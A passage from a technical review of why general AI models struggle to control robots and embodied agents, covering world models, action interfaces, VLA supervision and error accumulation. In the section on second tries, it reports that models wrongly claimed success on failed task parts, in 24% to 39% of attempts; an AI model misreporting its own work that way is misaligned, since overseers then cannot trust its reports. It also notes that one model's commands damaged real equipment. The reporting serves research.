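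Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini to sort 2,116 failures that occurred despite the real screenshots. Most often, the agent had misjudged whether the task was complete. The next most common problem was that the judge did not recognise which future brought the task closer to completion, and it often chose an action that had already failed. In the earlier formula, $f$ was perfect, but the agent failed because $V$ was poor.

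The study refutes the idea that more accurate predictions alone would improve these agents, but it does not show that agents can do without prediction. A tutorial already describes what many actions do, so it supplies some of the same knowledge. Without tutorials, the real screenshots raised success by 3 to 4 points. The judge also chose from only three candidates, so it could not pick a good action the agent had not proposed. All the models came from one family of fairly small open-weight models, and larger ones may use the same screenshots better.

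Mistakes are also often easier to undo in computer tasks than in physical ones. A user can close the wrong window or undo an edit, so trying an action to see its result carries little risk, while a robot that tips over a full cup cannot undo the spill. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found the same problem in embodied agents, which did not improve even with a perfect world model because they could not use its predictions.

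### LeCun's argument and the reply

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, founder of the world-model company AMI Labs, thinks that language models are the wrong foundation for agents. According to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese-language overview of the field, he doubts that a system counts as an agent if it cannot foresee the consequences of its actions. The idea that minds make such predictions goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out alternatives.

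LeCun argues that learning to predict the next word, as language models do, works well in programming and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable. Most information from the physical world is much less predictable, he said in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026). He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026) reports that he argued in November that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence.

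蒋 describes a 2024 experiment that fits this view. Researchers trained a language model on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave plausible routes but did badly when it had to make detours, which suggests that it had learned typical sequences of turns without a usable map of the streets.

LeCun also opposes having agents predict images pixel by pixel, which he calls a false problem in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. He proposes that they predict a more abstract description of what will happen. Wu and colleagues' results show why pixels may be a poor basis for prediction. They asked five video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, to show interlocking puzzles being taken apart, and none produced a physically possible sequence. Beams slid through one another, and in the harder puzzle some appeared, vanished or merged.

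The best reply to LeCun is that language-trained models may already be able to predict many consequences of actions, and may fail because they misread the starting state. The evidence comes from SpaceCast-Bench, a Zhejiang University test described in 雷峰网's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*. Models look at pictures of a real room, read that an object has moved or that the whole layout has rotated, and answer questions about the new arrangement without seeing it. The best of 21 models scored 58.0%, while humans scored 87.2%. When the researchers added the objects' positions, sizes and orientations as text, the commercial models gained 30.7 points on average, so these models could often work out the effect of a change once they knew the layout. Trace2Env supports this reply for text environments, since its world model is a language model with better records.

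The reply is much weaker for contact, friction and balance. Arithmetic is enough to work out where a bed will be after moving 1.5 metres north, but not whether a plate will slip. In the obstacle tasks by Maurya and colleagues, where these forces matter, exact positions helped GPT-5.5 only a little. LeCun's alternative is also unproven on these problems. 蒋 quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying it is still unclear what a world model should represent, or whether an internal model of physical reality would give AI the flexible understanding that its advocates hope for.

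## Turning a decision into movement

The fourth explanation of the gap is that the action interface is unsuitable. If so, the same model should do much better on the same robot when it can give its commands in another form.

### From motor torques to ready-made skills

Interfaces differ in how much of a movement they leave to the model. The table runs from the lowest to the highest.

| The model issues | The model must get right | Other software supplies |
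|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | The turning force at every joint, many times a second | Almost nothing |
| Joint angles | The posture of the whole arm or body | Torques that reach and hold each angle |
| Hand positions | Where the hand goes, how it points and when it grips | The joint angles, and often a path to them |
| Controller code | Rules that turn sensor readings into commands | Fast, repeated execution of the rules |
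| A training set-up | The reward, the network and the training schedule | Trial and error that finds the network's weights |
| Commands to a pretrained policy | A speed, a direction or a short instruction | Coordinated movement learned beforehand |

A controller that works in torques has to hold the robot up against gravity and correct every disturbance in time. Most trained robot policies avoid this. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), they usually output positions 5 to 50 times a second, and a servo running up to 1,000 times a second converts each position into torque. For a single joint, the usual rule is

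$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) + K_d\,(\dot q^{*} - \dot q)$$

where $q$ is the measured angle, $q^{*}$ the target, and the dotted symbols are the corresponding speeds. The fixed numbers $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how hard the motor pushes back. If a heavy plate pulls the arm down, the difference between target and angle grows and the motor pushes harder, without a new command. The drawback is that a position command does not state how hard to press, which matters for wiping a table or pushing a plug into a socket.

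Hand positions are easier to judge from an image than joint angles. Inverse kinematics computes the joint angles that put the hand in a desired place. For an arm with two segments of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ that moves in a plane, the hand is at

$$x = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin\theta_1 + l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

and solving for the elbow angle gives

$$\cos\theta_2 = \frac{x^2+y^2-l_1^2-l_2^2}{2\,l_1 l_2}$$

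Suppose both segments are 40 centimetres long and the target is 50 centimetres ahead and 30 up. Then $\cos\theta_2 = 0.0625$, so the elbow bends by 86 degrees either way, with the shoulder at −12 or 74 degrees. Both postures put the hand in the same place, but one may push the elbow into the table. If the computed value of $\cos\theta_2$ exceeds 1, the target is out of reach. If a model had to write the angles itself, a 5-degree error at the shoulder would make the hand miss by about 5 centimetres.

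An arm with seven joints can usually place its hand at a target in infinitely many postures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that the software below the model has to determine whether the hand can reach the target, which posture to use and how to avoid collisions. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program. It rejects unreachable targets, plans a path for the joints, sends 25 commands a second and reports how far the hand ended up from the target. It does not guarantee that the path is free of collisions, and the model still has to estimate the target's coordinates from ordinary camera images.

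Inverse kinematics can also turn a reasonable target into a dangerous movement. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, had GPT-6-Astra control a simulated two-armed robot by specifying hand positions. In 31 of 510 episodes, a wrist turned by 90 degrees or more within 0.8 seconds, which could damage a real motor. The VLA they tested alongside it never turned a wrist that fast.

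### The same robots through different interfaces

The Embody suite by Berman and colleagues compares several of these interfaces on the same robot bodies. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced by setting its motors directly, but could not make it stand up. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 did far worse than Opus at direct control. When the models wrote a Python controller instead, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 were about as good as the best Claude models, which balanced the robot for nearly two seconds, close to the length of the test. Because the robot and the task were the same, this is good evidence that direct control had limited the two models' performance.

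Their successes were fragile. The robot started over after each failed attempt, and only a few models balanced it robustly on the first try. When the robot's starting positions included lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

Even with a better interface, no model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed pose, whether by controlling it directly, writing code or training a controller. Newer models did keep it balanced for longer when it started upright.

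Training a controller gives the model the most freedom of these three methods, but also more ways to go wrong, because the model writes the reward, designs the network and manages the training. A badly chosen reward trains the controller to do the wrong thing. On the simple balancing devices and a pinball-like game, nearly all models did worse this way than by writing code. The exception was GPT-5.4 on the pinball-like game, where only it consistently trained a competent controller.

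Models controlled the robot arm through an interface that was already fairly high-level, commanding movements of the hand rather than the joints. Even so, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in only 11 of 200 attempts at LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and some models never succeeded. Newer models reached and grasped the right object more often than older ones, but usually failed later in the task.

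Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, report 84.9% success on LIBERO for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in Embody. Their agent wrote a script, ran it in the simulator and revised it based on the result until the script worked or the agent gave up. It also received the true positions of all objects, so the difference from the Embody results cannot be attributed to code alone. Success also depended on retries, falling to 70.6% when the agent was limited to ten attempts. In a second set of tasks, the agent never managed to insert a peg into a hole, which requires accuracy of less than a centimetre, even though it had exact positions.

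Berman and colleagues' models did more with pretrained policies. When a policy controlled the legs, the models steered the four-legged robot through simple mazes and searches, which a model still struggling to make the robot stand could not yet do. The navigation and balancing scores cannot be compared directly because the tasks were different.

### Too slow to balance

According to Berman and colleagues, keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes a decision about every 12 milliseconds. Without reasoning, the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

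A rough calculation shows why this rules out direct control of a real humanoid. If the body is treated as a weight at height $l$ above the feet, a small lean $\theta_0$ grows as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$$

With the weight 70 centimetres up, a lean of 1 degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.1 seconds, before the model has issued its next command. In the first 12 milliseconds, the lean grows by only 0.1%, which a small correction can undo.

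Berman and colleagues paused the simulator for the legged robots because the models were too slow to control them in real time. Their results for direct control therefore show what the models could do if they were fast enough, and real robots would do worse. A fixed arm can hold still while the model computes its next action, so slowness is a poor explanation for the low success rates on LIBERO.

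Code and pretrained policies avoid the problem because the fast part of the loop runs without the model. In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 program a real robot dog on its own. It connected to the sensors and wrote working control software in under ten minutes, while the faster human team had needed three hours the year before. But its program could not gently knock a beach ball back to the starting point, which requires constant small corrections as the ball rolls. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, though people succeeded when they steered the robot by hand.

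A model that issues hand positions can save time by commanding longer movements, but it then receives images less often. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, a typical command from GPT-6-Astra ran for 1.6 seconds before the next image arrived. Of the two pretrained policies used for comparison, one received a new image every second and the other every third of a second. If an object slipped early in a movement, GPT-6-Astra could not detect it until the movement ended, and the retries used up the remaining steps.

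Models are also poor at judging how long a movement should take. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) varied how many time steps the robot spent on each of GPT-6-Astra's commands, with 60 attempts per setting at tabletop tasks. The success rate was 40% with four steps, 58% with eight, 43% with 15 and 22% with 30. The model chose much the same targets regardless of the number of steps, so the arm ran out of time before reaching them when it had too few steps and moved slowly when it had too many. Having the model plan its next move while the arm was still moving did not help, because the model had trouble predicting where the arm would be.

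### Supervising a trained policy

A VLA can supply the fast, practised movements that a general model lacks. Berman and colleagues combined the two on LIBERO. At each step, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed an action, which the general model could accept, edit or replace.

Every model completed far more tasks when supervising MolmoAct than when controlling the arm by itself, but all did substantially worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor. Mythos Preview fell further short than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 had some success, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. These results rest on only 36 attempts per model, and any success counts as an improvement because MolmoAct scored zero.

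How often a model follows the VLA is a poor measure of its judgement. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted proposals about as often on the new tasks, where MolmoAct was useless, as on the familiar ones. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed it closely on familiar tasks but much less on new ones.

Simple arithmetic explains why supervising a good policy is a losing game for a weak model. Suppose the policy alone would succeed in a share $p$ of attempts, and the model succeeds in a share $m$ of the attempts it takes over. If it takes over a share $h$ of the attempts that would have succeeded and a share $d$ of those that would have failed, supervision helps only when

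$$(1-p)\,d\,m > p\,h\,(1-m)$$

If a policy succeeds 80% of the time and the model supervising it succeeds 5% of the time, a supervisor that spots every coming failure and takes over raises the success rate by only one percentage point. If it also takes over 2% of the attempts that would have succeeded, those takeovers lose 1.5 points, more than it gained. The formula assumes the supervisor takes over the whole attempt, whereas real supervisors can change single steps, but it shows how little room for error the models in Embody had.

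Stronger models have more to gain. In the October 2026 tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-6-Astra could hand control to a pretrained policy for up to ten seconds at a time:

| | Policy alone | GPT-6-Astra alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| With π0.5, a VLA | 41.4% | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| With InternW0-Δ, a world-action model | 49.2% | 46.7% | 56.0% |

Each combination beat both of its parts, unlike in Embody, where the VLA was much better than its supervisors at the familiar tasks.

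The combinations still failed some tasks that the model or the policy could do alone. The model handed over most of the work even on tasks where the policy rarely succeeded. It could not specify which step the policy should do next, because the policy always received the original instruction for the whole task. Handovers also caused accidents. When the model regained control, it often moved one arm without commanding the other to keep holding its object. A dropped object or other disruption soon followed in 17% to 19% of these cases.

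How a model and a VLA share control can matter more than either component. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6-Astra alone completed 90% of attempts. When it could choose at each step whether to act or let a VLA act, success fell to 58% because it relied too much on the VLA. When the VLA proposed every action and GPT-6-Astra refined it, success was 97%. The gain over GPT-6-Astra alone is four attempts in 60, which could be chance, but the difference between the two ways of sharing control is far too large to be chance.

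### Programs with and without ready-made parts

A model that controls a robot by writing programs depends on the functions it can call. Early systems provided functions that left the model little to solve, such as one that stacks a list of objects in order. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such functions help by having 12 models write programs for seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another.

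At the easiest level, a model could call one function to get the exact position of "the red cube" and another to move the hand there. At the next level, the same functions had to find the cube from camera and depth images. Fu and colleagues then replaced the functions with their parts, so the model had to outline the cube in the image, convert the depth readings into 3D points, choose a grasp, transform it from the camera's coordinates to the robot's, and call inverse kinematics. At the hardest level, they also removed the examples of how to use each part.

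Average success fell at every level. Some of the drop came from programs with errors that kept them from running, but programs that ran also failed more often. Human experts' programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched them at the hardest level. But the experts had an advantage because they could test and debug their programs first, while each model had one try.

Models improved when they could read their program's output and error messages and then write more code. Adding camera images to this feedback made them worse, but they did better when a second VLM described in words what had changed in the scene. Fu and colleagues suspect that models have had little training in combining code with pictures of physical work. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may use images better, as Embody's did.

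The researchers then built an agent called CaP-Agent0, which used only the low-level parts. It received written descriptions of the scene, a library of nine helper functions drawn from earlier successful programs, and several candidate programs at each turn, which it merged into one. It matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. This time the agent had the advantage, since it could look at the result and try again, while each human program ran once. Still, its performance shows that models can rebuild much of the structure that human designers used to provide.

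Programs also adapt to changed instructions better than some trained policies. On a modified version of LIBERO where the instruction named a different object from the one in the original task, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 14% to 18% of attempts, depending on the group of tasks, and π0.5 in at most 1%. When only the objects' positions were swapped, π0.5 did better in two of the three groups.

A program can do only what its functions allow. *MobiAgent* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested CaP-X on a mobile robot and found that it reliably reached the object but often failed to grasp it. In that test, CaP-X's only function for handling objects was grasping, so it could not attempt to press a button or put something down.

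### Robots as tools

Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in a September 2026 essay that if models can work through existing interfaces, they may not need robots built for them. He compares a robot to a calculator or a web browser, which a language model can use as a tool without being designed for it.

Isola's argument is mainly about how fast the ability could spread. Today most robots run their own models, customised to one type of body, and adding intelligence to a new robot takes substantial engineering. A general model runs in a data centre and is not tied to any body. A manufacturer could connect a robot to it with just a software update that sends the model sensor readings and accepts its commands. Existing robots could then improve whenever the model did, without new hardware, even while dedicated systems remained better at any given job. Isola concedes that general models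 are slow and may be less reliable, and warns that hackers could exploit the connection.

The experiments support his argument for robots that come with a good controller, but not for a humanoid that exposes only its motors. A robot dog that already walks needs only a speed and a direction, and many factory arms accept hand positions as commands. For some robots, unreliability is also a more serious obstacle than slowness. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing GPT-6-Astra on real arms after its commands damaged equipment, so a useful connection between model and robot also needs limits on speed, force and reach.

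### How much of the gap belongs to the interface

Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring how much the interface contributes to the gap, because they changed one part of the harness at a time. When GPT-6-Astra commanded joint angles, it succeeded in 43% of attempts if it could use inverse kinematics to compute them, and in 20% if it had to work them out itself. Its success rate also fell from 58% to 40% when it had to write every intermediate position of a movement instead of giving a target for software to move towards smoothly.

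The model did no better commanding hand positions than commanding joint angles with inverse kinematics available. Given the choice, it usually wrote code to convert hand positions into joint angles. With the right tools, a capable model can therefore make up for an awkward interface, and the form of the command matters less than whether software does the geometry.

The model's visual input mattered at least as much. Larger images raised the success rate from 65% to 83%, and removing the wrist camera lowered it from 65% to 30%. Even with the larger images, the model misjudged the positions of objects by an average of 9 centimetres, an error that no action interface can correct. In failed grasps, the gripper missed by an average of 11 centimetres.

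Changing the model while keeping the interface has an even larger effect. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same software for commanding hand positions. GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9% and GPT-5.5 in 0.9%. Inverse kinematics doubled Astra's success rate, but the same improvement would still leave GPT-5.5 failing about 98% of the time.

The interface therefore explains most of the failure when a model has to balance a body in real time, and perhaps half of it when a capable model has to compute joint angles. For an arm that already accepts hand positions, most of the gap has other causes. Precise contact remains hard through every interface. On the four EBench tasks that demand the most precision, such as putting a peg in a hole, GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 11% of attempts alone and in 8% to 13% with help from a pretrained policy.

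## How errors add up and whether models correct them

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will still fail most tasks that take 30 steps, unless it corrects some of its errors. The gap between answering and acting may therefore exist because models don't correct their errors. How much of the gap this explains depends on how fast errors add up and on what models do after an action fails.

### A simple model of accumulating errors

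Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step fails with probability $e$, and the agent repairs a failure with probability $r$. A step ruins the episode only if it fails and the agent doesn't repair it, which happens with probability $e(1-r)$. The episode succeeds if no step ruins it:

$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^n$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $n = 30$, an agent that never repairs its errors succeeds in $0.95^{30}$, or 21%, of episodes. An agent that repairs 80% of them succeeds in $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, the same as an agent that makes a fifth as many errors and repairs none. This repair rate also raises the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time from about 14 to about 69.

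To repair a failure, the agent has to notice it and then fix it. If it notices a share $d$ of its failures and fixes a share $c$ of those, it repairs a share $r = dc$ overall. An agent that notices 70% of its failures and fixes 80% of those has $r = 0.56$. Its success rate over 30 steps is then 51%, compared with 74% if it noticed every failure.

The formula assumes that every step must succeed, that all steps are equally hard, and that failures are independent. Real tasks break these assumptions. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its episodes and fails 10% of its steps in the other half, perhaps because of a bad camera angle. Its average error rate is still 5%, but without any repairs it succeeds in 52% of episodes over 30 steps. The formula also assumes that repairs take no steps and do no harm. A robot that picks up a dropped plate uses steps that count towards its limit and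 may knock over a glass.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same after a mistake. In 2010, the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed what can happen when it rises in agents that learn by imitating an expert, as most VLAs do. During training, such an agent sees only the situations the expert encountered. Its first mistake may put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

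Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it stays on the expert's path and, in the worst case, gets every step wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake at step $t$ of $T$ then leads to $T - t + 1$ wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

In the worst case, the expected number of errors grows with the square of the number of steps. With a 1% error rate per step, an agent whose mistakes don't lead to further mistakes makes an average of 0.3 errors over 30 steps, compared with 4.65 in the worst case. Over 60 steps, the averages are 0.6 and 18.3.

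In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the examples collected so far. The process then repeats. Because the learner practises on situations that its own mistakes cause, its total error grows only in proportion to the horizon, as long as a single mistake isn't too hard to undo, as breaking a plate would be.

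Imitation errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, such as joint angles or hand positions. A learner almost never reproduces such an action exactly, so it usually drifts slightly off the expert's path. In 2025, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved that this error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert moves smoothly and the robot's physics dampen small disturbances. Their proof covers learners that train only on the expert's data and choose a single action that varies smoothly with the state. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, as many VLAs do, can avoid this exponential growth.

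These results don't establish how fast errors grow for a general VLM, because it did not learn to control the robot by copying an expert. But it can still encounter situations that are rare in its training data, such as a cup lying on its side under the gripper.

### How well the model fits

The earlier calculation for SpatialAct came close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's scene success rate of 21%, but it assumed five errors per scene. That number is a guess, because Liu and colleagues sort indoor scenes into groups with one to three errors, four to six, and seven or more, and give no average. The formula would predict 37% with three errors per scene and 10% with seven, so the close match is not evidence for the formula.

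Gemini was 72% accurate on single repairs and could retry failed ones, so the formula would predict a repair rate above 72%. The actual rate was 41%, which counts against the formula. If Gemini had fixed each error independently with a probability of 41%, it would have fully repaired a scene with five errors only about once in 85 attempts. Its actual rate of full repairs was higher, which may be partly because some scenes had only one or two errors. Its successes probably also cluster, with nearly all errors fixed in some scenes and few in others.

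The objects in a scene also affect one another. Gemini removed a smaller share of the errors in city layouts than in rooms, but it fully repaired more of the city layouts. Liu and colleagues suggest that city layouts are simpler and their objects depend less on each other, so fixing the main errors is more often enough. They also show two ways a repair can fail. In one example, GLM-5V-Turbo misjudged whether there was a conflict, and in another it identified the conflict but chose the wrong correction.

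Task length alone cannot explain why models fail, because models from the same families complete very long software tasks. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If such a task takes 500 commands, the formula implies that only about 0.14% of the commands cause damage that the model doesn't repair. Mistakes in software are easier to undo. They are also often easier to notice, because tests and error messages show what went wrong, while a robot often gets only another picture.

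### What models do after a failed action

Models in VisGym often repeated one action, ignored feedback and stopped before reaching the goal. For example, they kept rotating an object by the same angle when they needed smaller turns to line it up, and walked into a wall again after a message reported the collision. They also returned to places they had already explored and failed to detect when an object was already aligned. Wang and colleagues found these patterns by having GPT-4.1 list the unwanted behaviours in each episode and then grouping them.

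In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat a failed request, using 200 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated apartment, and 134 in a version of ALFWorld that shows images. When a model requests something impossible, such as grabbing a glass that is out of reach, the scene stays the same. The model receives a message that the action was invalid or unreachable and that it should try a different one. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns and the overall success rates.

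| | Episodes with a failed action | Failures followed by the same request | Success after a failed action | Success without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, Qwen3.5-4B | 64.5% | 74.5% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| VirtualHome, Qwen3.5-9B | 53.5% | 33.0% | 9.3% | 10.8% |
| VirtualHome, Qwen3.5-27B | 29.0% | 8.3% | 37.9% | 72.5% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 73.9% | 71.8% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.9% | 41.7% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
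| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 75.4% | 18.4% | 25.7% | 30.3% |

Larger models repeated failed requests much less often. In most rows, however, episodes with a failed action succeeded nearly as often as episodes without one. A rejected request uses up only one step, so it rarely makes an episode fail by itself, and the smaller models mostly failed for other reasons. The exception is the largest model in VirtualHome, which succeeded about half as often in episodes with a failed action. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference, because they cause more failed actions and more failed episodes.

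A model can also avoid repeating a failed request without finding a better one. Albinhassan and colleagues counted an episode as stuck in a loop if it contained five identical requests in a row or six steps alternating between two actions. Embodied-R1.5, a model trained for robot tasks, repeated a failed request in VirtualHome only 4.6% of the time, but it got stuck in a loop in 58% of tasks. In one episode, it reached the appliance, failed to operate it, and then kept turning back and forth.

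Agents can also prevent errors instead of recovering from them. Albinhassan and colleagues built an agent in which a VLM first looks around and records where the relevant objects are. A language model then plans from that record, while a program with rules for every action blocks impossible steps. A search compares the remaining plans. With this method, the 27B model completed 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks, up from 26.9% when it chose each action from the current image. It completed only 32.3% without the search and 29.2% without the blocking.

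In the formula, this method lowers $e$ but does not change $r$. The agent carries out its final plan without checking the results, which works in a simulator where every permitted action succeeds, but a real gripper can drop a plate even when picking it up is permitted.

### Whether a second try works

Failed movements can do more harm than rejected requests, because a gripper that misses an object may push it away. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked each attempt at each part of 22 simulated manipulation tasks. One task, setting up a laboratory machine, has four parts: placing a plate, closing the lid, securing the latch and turning a knob.

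GPT-6-Astra completed 34% of all parts on the first try, 43% within two tries and 50% after five or more. The second try therefore completed 14% of the parts left unfinished by the first. If each later try had completed the same share of the remaining parts, the total after five tries would have been 63%. Some episodes ended before the model could try again, which explains part of the shortfall. The rest of the shortfall suggests that the failures left after two tries are harder to fix.

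Whether a model's next try succeeds depends heavily on what went wrong on the first. When the models had chosen a workable approach but carried it out imprecisely, Astra succeeded on the next try 33% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 37% of the time, using an interface that let them position a virtual gripper before moving the robot. With an interface that provided only colour and depth images, the rates were 26% and 27%.

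Models were worse at abandoning an unworkable approach, such as gripping a block from above when it can only be reached from the side. After a wrong approach, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a wrong one again on 76% of its retries. It recovered only 2% of the time, while Fable recovered 26% of the time. Retries hardly helped when a model had misunderstood the scene, but only 2% to 6% of attempted parts ended that way.

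If each try has a one in three chance of fixing an error, an agent needs four independent tries to repair 80% of its errors, and more if it keeps making the same mistake.

Models did not retry many of the parts they failed, because they wrongly claimed success and then moved on to the next part or ended the episode. These false claims ranged from 24% of attempted parts for Astra to 39% for Claude Opus 5. Astra failed a little over 40% of the parts it attempted, so more than half of its failures probably involved a false claim.

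Better instructions do not seem to solve this problem. When Sharma and colleagues gave Astra a recording of a successful episode, its average score on five tasks rose from 53.5% to 73.0%, but the number of trials in which it failed and falsely claimed success stayed at 12 out of 50.

### Mechanisms that models do not discover

An agent can also get stuck because it never learns what an object does. In November 2026, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues tested this in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, using 50 mazes seen from above. Some contain locked doors with matching keys, or gates opened by a switch elsewhere. The models were told the goal and the six available commands, but not what keys and switches do. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-27B each attempted every maze once, and together they solved 6 of the 150 episodes.

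The models succeeded less often on longer episodes, as they would if errors accumulated. They solved 5 of 39 episodes whose shortest solution took 30 actions or fewer, 1 of 30 that took 31 to 45, and none of the 81 longer ones. But among mazes of up to 45 actions, length explained only about 1% of the variation in how far the models got, while the number of gates explained 26%.

No model solved any of the 105 episodes with a switch and a gate. In 38 of them, a model stood on a working switch, where a single "toggle" command would have opened the gate. Across all episodes, the models issued that command 132 times, but it flipped a switch only twice and opened a door 15 times. The doors show that the models could use the command when they recognised what an object was for. Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models failed to work out an unfamiliar mechanism by experimenting.

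That conclusion rests on a single unfamiliar mechanism, which appears as a circle on the floor and may have been hard to recognise. It also fits poorly with a preliminary test, in which the models solved 25 of 45 episodes when told how every mechanism worked and 27 when not told. The test doesn't refute the conclusion, because it used other mazes and described the current state in words.

The three models also got stuck in different ways. Claude walked into a wall in 91% of its last 30 actions before a failure. Kimi increasingly revisited places it had already been, from 3% of its actions in the first quarter of an episode to 21% in the last. Qwen increasingly turned on the spot. These figures partly reflect the stopping rule, which ended an episode after 30 consecutive actions that changed neither the agent's position, its inventory nor any mechanism. This rule ended 139 of the 150 episodes,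 so the final 30 actions were nearly always useless, and the figures mainly show which useless actions each model tended to take.

Claude also reasoned less when reconsidering was most necessary, writing a median of 234 tokens after a move that changed nothing, compared with 579 after a move that made progress.

A newer model can work out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on games that come without instructions. Astra turned what it observed into short logical rules about how each game worked. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its reasoning between requests. The large difference between the scores suggests that a model needs to retain what it learns from its experiments, as well as run them.

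### Removing feedback and history

To measure how much models rely on feedback, Wang and colleagues removed the messages that report blocked or illegal moves in four VisGym puzzles. All four models they tested did worse on average. Without the messages, a model can detect a blocked move only by comparing two pictures and seeing that nothing changed.

Guruprasad and colleagues found a larger effect in preliminary tests. Removing the written description of the current state and leaving only the image cut the number of solved episodes from 27 to 5 out of 45. The main experiment deliberately used this harder condition, so its six solved episodes understate what the models can do with more information.

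The same tests show that it helps models to look again after every action. The models solved 27 episodes when they chose one action at a time, 20 when they planned several steps per turn, and 11 when they had to write out the whole route in advance. A model that commits to a whole route cannot correct it, so $r$ is zero in the formula.

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests with GPT-6-Astra, run in October 2026 on simulated tasks from the RoboColiseum benchmark. The full harness supplies images, the robot's measured position, depth readings, a record of earlier decisions, and a summary of how each movement differed from the one the model requested. A decision is any action the model proposes, including those the harness rejects. The researchers changed one element of the harness at a time and ran ten picking tasks once in each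 condition.

| | Tasks completed | Decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 9 of 10 | 16.7 |
| No summary of requested and actual movement | 8 of 10 | 35.6 |
| No depth readings | 8 of 10 | 21.0 |
| No required check of where the target lies in the image | 8 of 10 | 43.7 |
| No description of the gripper's shape | 7 of 10 | 51.6 |
| Joint angles instead of hand positions | 8 of 10 | similar |
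| Approximate movements allowed | 10 of 10 | 46.9 |

Without movement feedback, success fell from 90% to 80%, but the difference comes from a single task, in which the model had to pick a block by its shape. That is too little to show that feedback improves success. The number of decisions, which more than doubled, is more informative. The average time per task also rose from 33 to 58 minutes. Astra could usually work out what had gone wrong because the images and measured positions still showed where the robot had ended up, but it took longer. Under a tight step limit, it could run out of steps on tasks it would otherwise complete.

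The last row shows that the model can correct itself from images. The full harness rejects a target that the arm cannot reach exactly, whereas the permissive version moves the arm as close as it can. With the permissive version, Astra used the images to detect the error and adjust its next movement. It completed all ten tasks this way but needed nearly three times as many decisions.

Huang and colleagues also tested the record of earlier decisions on a task of putting a block into a box, running each of four layouts once with the record and once without it. Astra completed all four with the record and two without it. If the record made no difference, both failures would fall in the runs without it 21% of the time, so the success rates alone are weak evidence that it helps.

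In both failed runs, Astra picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempts to place it. Each run lasted more than three hours, compared with 84 and 47 minutes for the same layouts with the record. Shortening the history helped some models in VisGym, but an agent with no record at all has no information about what it has already tried.

### Training a model to recover

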